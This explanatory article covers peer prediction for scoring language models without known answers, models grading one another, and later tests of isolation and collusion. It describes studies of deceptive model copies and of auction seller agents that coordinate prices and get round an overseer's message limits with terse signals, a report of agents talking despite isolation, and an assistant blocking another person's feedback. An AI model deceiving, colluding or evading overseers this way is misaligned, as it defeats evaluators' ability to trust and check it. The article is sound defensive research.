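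Suppose the question is how long swallowed gum stays in the body, and the target correctly answers a few days. The expert at first gives that answer a 50% chance. The source scores 0.47 if its answer raises this to 80%, and −0.51 if it gives a false answer that lowers it to 30%. Each participant is paired with every other as both source and target, but only its scores as a source count.

Real answers are hundreds of words long, and the expert has to predict each one in full, including the reasoning. Qiu and colleagues first show it three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how each participant tends to respond.

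### What the theorem assumes

If participants and experts share a prior (the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related), honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. An honest participant's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the others' answers, which measures how much one helps to predict the other. Altering an answer can reduce this information but cannot increase it. A reversible change leaves it the same, so participants who all reported the opposite of their beliefs would have the same expected score, as under the many-task rule for graders.

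The proof covers only reports that depend on the participant's own answer to the question, so it doesn't apply to conventions like the essay graders' first-word rule. Under this score, on average, the honest graders in that example would earn 0.13 and the graders following the convention would earn 0.69.

Instead of a shared prior, a second theorem assumes that participants and experts draw their priors independently from one population. It shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of both. Suppose beliefs about an answer's probability differ by at most a factor of 2.7, and learning one answer changes the probability of another by at most the same factor. To ensure with 95% confidence that nobody gains more than 0.1 by lying about a four-option question, the theorem's formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free text of up to about 1,000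 characters, it requires 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the experiments used only a handful of models, so this guarantee does little to explain their results.

### Weak experts and weak judges

Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with an ordinary AI judge, a model that rates each answer from 1 to 10. They used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the correct answers only to check the results. In one test they measured how closely each method's scores correlated with whether the answers were right.

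| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | **0.19** | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | **0.24** |

Peer prediction did better than the judge with the smallest models, but the judge did better with models of a billion parameters or more. With the largest expert, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to a capable expert's ability to work out much of the target's answer without the source. That ability could make the score uninformative, but it doesn't explain why the correlation turned negative.

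They attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. This accounts for only part of the shortfall, because a bell-shaped score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have a correlation of about 0.80 if half the answers were right.

Scores averaged over whole domains correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. When Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters took part together, the larger ones generally scored higher.

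To test deception, the researchers ran copies of one model, telling some to answer honestly and others to give convincing falsehoods. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings were worse than random guesses at telling honest copies from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The pattern also held for a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

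However, a weaker expert was not always better. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% of questions when the participants had 7 billion parameters, while a 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 81% when they had 1.5 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, so in practice the method needs some correct answers.

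They also used the score for training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

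### Copies of one model

Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers for that training, and only one had instructions to deceive. Most of the answers were therefore honest, so a score that only rewarded resemblance to the majority might have produced a similar improvement.

Qiu and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers scored higher than the honest participants once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed with three deceivers. Tests with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, also favoured honesty when the expert was weak. Resemblance to the majority therefore can't be the whole explanation, but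 honesty's advantage depends on the choice of expert. The deceivers in these tests had no chance to agree on a story, and deceivers who coordinated might score higher.

Copies fit the first theorem fairly well because they share a prior. But honesty in the theorem means reporting what one believes, and copies may believe the same falsehood, as the copies that traded on prediction markets often did. If most copies believe that gum stays in the body for years, repeating that mistake will usually help a weak expert predict the other answers. A very well-informed expert might have learned that a correct answer from one model often accompanies a popular mistake from another, and could then reward the correct answer, but an expert with 135 million parameters is unlikely to have learned this.

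The second theorem relies on a large and varied population, and a thousand copies of one model amount to a single draw from that population. Models from different developers provide more variety, but if they learned from the same web pages, their priors aren't independent either.

Related methods try to use a wider variety of models. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* uses models built on different base models to assess a generator's answers, and rewards these assessors according to a measure of mutual information. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have several models answer in turn, then combine the answers and train the models on the result. If the later models can read the earlier answers, one confident mistake could shape the combined answer that all the models learn from.

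### Models that grade one another

Stronger models have also graded one another directly. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write 35 questions each, answer all 420 and rate every answer from 1 to 10. A model's score was its average rating from the other 11.

The researchers checked these scores by applying the same grading to two tests with known answers. Across the 12 models, peer scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The models' ratings of their own answers on TruthfulQA had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.54. The models may have seen both tests during training, so they could grade unfamiliar questions less accurately.

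Details unrelated to quality also affected the ratings. When the order of the answers was fixed, the model whose answer came first scored 0.39 points more than when the order was random. Showing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others. The average correlation between two judges' ratings was 0.61, but this doesn't show how independent their errors were, because judges also agree when they correctly recognise a good answer. Margalit and colleagues warn that judges that agree may share training data or systematic errors.

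The graders had nothing to gain from their own ranks. If they had, excluding self-ratings would not have stopped them from improving those ranks, because each model still controls an eleventh of every rival's score. Giving a rival 1 instead of 8 would lower that rival's average by 0.64 points. A strict judge can also gain an advantage without intending to, since taking one point off every rating lowers each rival's average by 0.09 and leaves its own unchanged. The stricter judges in the study tended to score higher, and this effect may account for a small part of that. Models that write the questions could also favour topics they are good at. The average model scored only 0.04 points more on its own questions than on others', but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 more and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.47 less.

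### Showing models their peers' answers

All these schemes work best if each model answers before seeing the others' answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested how much seeing other answers changes a model's own. Four small models answered questions, read the views of six invented people and answered again. A classifier then estimated the probability that each new answer supported a particular false claim. On TruthfulQA, this probability averaged 14.2% when a model answered twice without reading any views, 9.0% when all six people were right and 32.6% when all six were wrong. When all six were wrong, the average was 39.7% if one of them was called a "team leader" or given a similar title, and 25.5% if none was.

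Under peer prediction, a participant has a reason to show its answer to others if it can. If they adopt its view, their answers become easier to predict from its own, whether or not the view is true.

Language models used as judges also change their ratings in response to peers' views. Guerra and colleagues had six models rate the same answers with and without seeing the six people's views. They summarised each model's reaction as a number from their statistical model, which can be converted into a change in the odds of a higher rating.

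| Judge | Estimated effect | Odds of a higher rating when all peers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | × 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.01 | × 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | × 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | × 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | × 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | × 0.72 |

The model assumes an equal and opposite effect when all the peers were wrong. Mistral therefore became more generous when the peers were right, while Gemma became harsher. These figures are for TruthfulQA. Qwen's effect was higher on the other two tests, at +0.26 and +0.46.

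The effect doesn't show whether a judge conforms to its peers, because the calculation doesn't account for whether the answer being rated agreed with those peers. Some of the harshness may be good judgement, since six correct answers make it easier to spot a wrong one. But two evaluators who show their judges different material could rank the same systems differently. Averaging the judges could also hide the problem, because their reactions partly cancel out.

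The ratings were unreliable even without peers. The four small judges gave known correct answers a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they could see the official answer.

### Agents that can exchange messages

Seeing other answers can mislead models that have no plan to cooperate. If agents can also send messages, they can coordinate deliberately. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In half of the 20 sessions, sellers could send one another a message in each of 30 rounds. The instructions didn't suggest colluding.

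Another model, which read the sellers' reasoning but not their messages, found more attempts to coordinate when the sellers could message each other. The sellers also asked for higher prices, and their prices became more similar. In one message, a seller urged the others to "hold firm on higher asks".

It is less clear that this worked. With messages, the average sale price was $90.52 and total profit averaged $451, compared with $87.71 and $613 without them, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both measures. Sellers who hold out for a high price can lose sales. Participants in peer prediction wouldn't face that risk, because no buyer can turn down their answers, so collusion might benefit them more.

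An overseer that read the messages reduced coordination, and the average price fell to $86.24. When it detected blatant collusion, it limited all messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent "wait" or an arrow pointing down. But when a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average price was about $96 with or without an overseer.

The sellers in this comparison were GPT-4.1, a model much weaker than today's. Current agents can be difficult to keep apart. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents in an evaluation had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated.

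### Changing the feedback that other agents learn from

An agent may also influence another through the people who train it. In reward learning, an AI system infers its goals from people's choices or comments. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) points out that if several systems learn this way, one may gain by changing the feedback another receives.

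In Ward's example, two people want different mixes of two vaccines, and each has an AI assistant that must learn its user's preference. Both assistants then make vaccines, and the overall mix matters to both people. If the first assistant can stop the second person from giving feedback, the second assistant never learns what that person wants and is less likely to work against the first person's wishes. The first assistant would do this to serve its own user. Nobody has tampered with its reward, and an inspection of its training data would find nothing wrong.

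Ward proposes building in the assumption that people's values are similar. The second person's choices then tell the first assistant something about its own user, so it has a reason to leave them alone. It will still interfere if

gain from changing the feedback > value of seeing the genuine feedback

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this protection is temporary, because once the first assistant has learned all it can about its user, it gains nothing from genuine feedback from anyone else and the incentive returns. Ward had raised the same problem and was unsure whether to endorse the assumption, which may also be false.

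Ward also proved that if an agent can make a person behave in any way, and the behaviour it chooses doesn't depend on what the person wants, an observer can learn nothing about the person's wishes from their behaviour. An observer who can't rule out such manipulation faces the same difficulty even if it never happens.

### Estimating performance without competition

Evaluators face a similar problem when agents affect one another's results. In *Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design*, Toulis, Parkes and colleagues (2015) study a company that tests two marketing firms and gives a contract to the winner. The company wants to know how well each firm would do without competition, so each firm's score should estimate that.

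A weaker firm can sometimes improve its chance of winning by running a riskier campaign, even one with a lower average profit. Suppose its rival's campaign has an average profit of 9 and a variance of 1, and each firm has one test customer. The weaker firm has a 6% chance of winning with a campaign that averages 2 with a variance of 20, but a 23% chance with one that averages 1.5 with a variance of 100. (The paper's figures of 12% and 36% don't follow from its formula.) When the variance depends on the average in a known way, the company can rescale the results so that riskier campaigns gain no advantage. For purchase counts, it can use the square root of each firm's average.

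Another difficulty is that word of mouth from a firm's campaign may also increase sales among its rival's test customers. A firm that wants to win will then avoid campaigns that spread widely, even though these may be the best ones for the company.

Toulis and colleagues repair this by using two groups of customers and assigning half of each group to each firm. A firm's campaign may work better in one group than in the other, but its score now includes its customers in both. Let γ be the fraction of a campaign's effect that reaches customers assigned to the rival. Their equations then imply

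firm's lead in the test = (1 − γ) × (own result without competition − rival's result without competition)

Suppose γ is one half and the rival would achieve 10 without competition.

| Firm's campaign | Result without competition | Lead in the original test | Lead in the repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: 6 among its own customers, 6 elsewhere | **12** | 0.5 | **1** |
| Narrow: 7 among its own customers, 1 elsewhere | **8** | 4 | **−1** |

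The rival's campaign has an effect of 5 in each place. The original test rewards the narrow campaign, while the repaired test rewards the broad one. The company must know γ to estimate each firm's result without competition, but it can choose the winner without knowing γ, as long as γ is the same for both firms. If a firm could sabotage only the customers assigned to its rival, the test would reward it for doing so.

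With AI agents, an evaluator can often avoid the problem by running each agent alone. For tasks that need several agents, Toulis and colleagues' definition of performance suggests filling the other places with copies of the same agent. That removes the rivalry, but the copies may be especially good at colluding if they share habits or can exchange messages.

### What to hide and what to test

An agent should not be able to see its peers' answers before giving its own, either directly or through shared files, logs or memory. The expert's example questions and the judge's instructions should also stay hidden, because they show what kind of answer will score well. If models grade one another, they should not learn who wrote an answer or how a particular rival graded them, since that would let them trade favours. An agent may have good reason to read feedback from another agent's user to learn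 what that user wants, but it should not be able to edit the feedback or contact the user while they are giving it.

Hiding information doesn't make models independent. An evaluator can test their independence by giving them questions with known answers and measuring how often they agree and how often they make the same mistake. Using models from different developers is a reasonable start, but it doesn't replace this test.

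Evaluators should also test isolation, for example by placing a random phrase in one agent's files and searching for it in the other agents' answers. To test whether a score rewards coordination, they could tell a few copies to follow an irrelevant convention and see whether their scores rise. They should increase the number of deceivers until agents no longer score better by being honest, and repeat this whenever they change the expert. Judges should rate some answers both with and without the surrounding conversation, and evaluators should report each judge's results separately.
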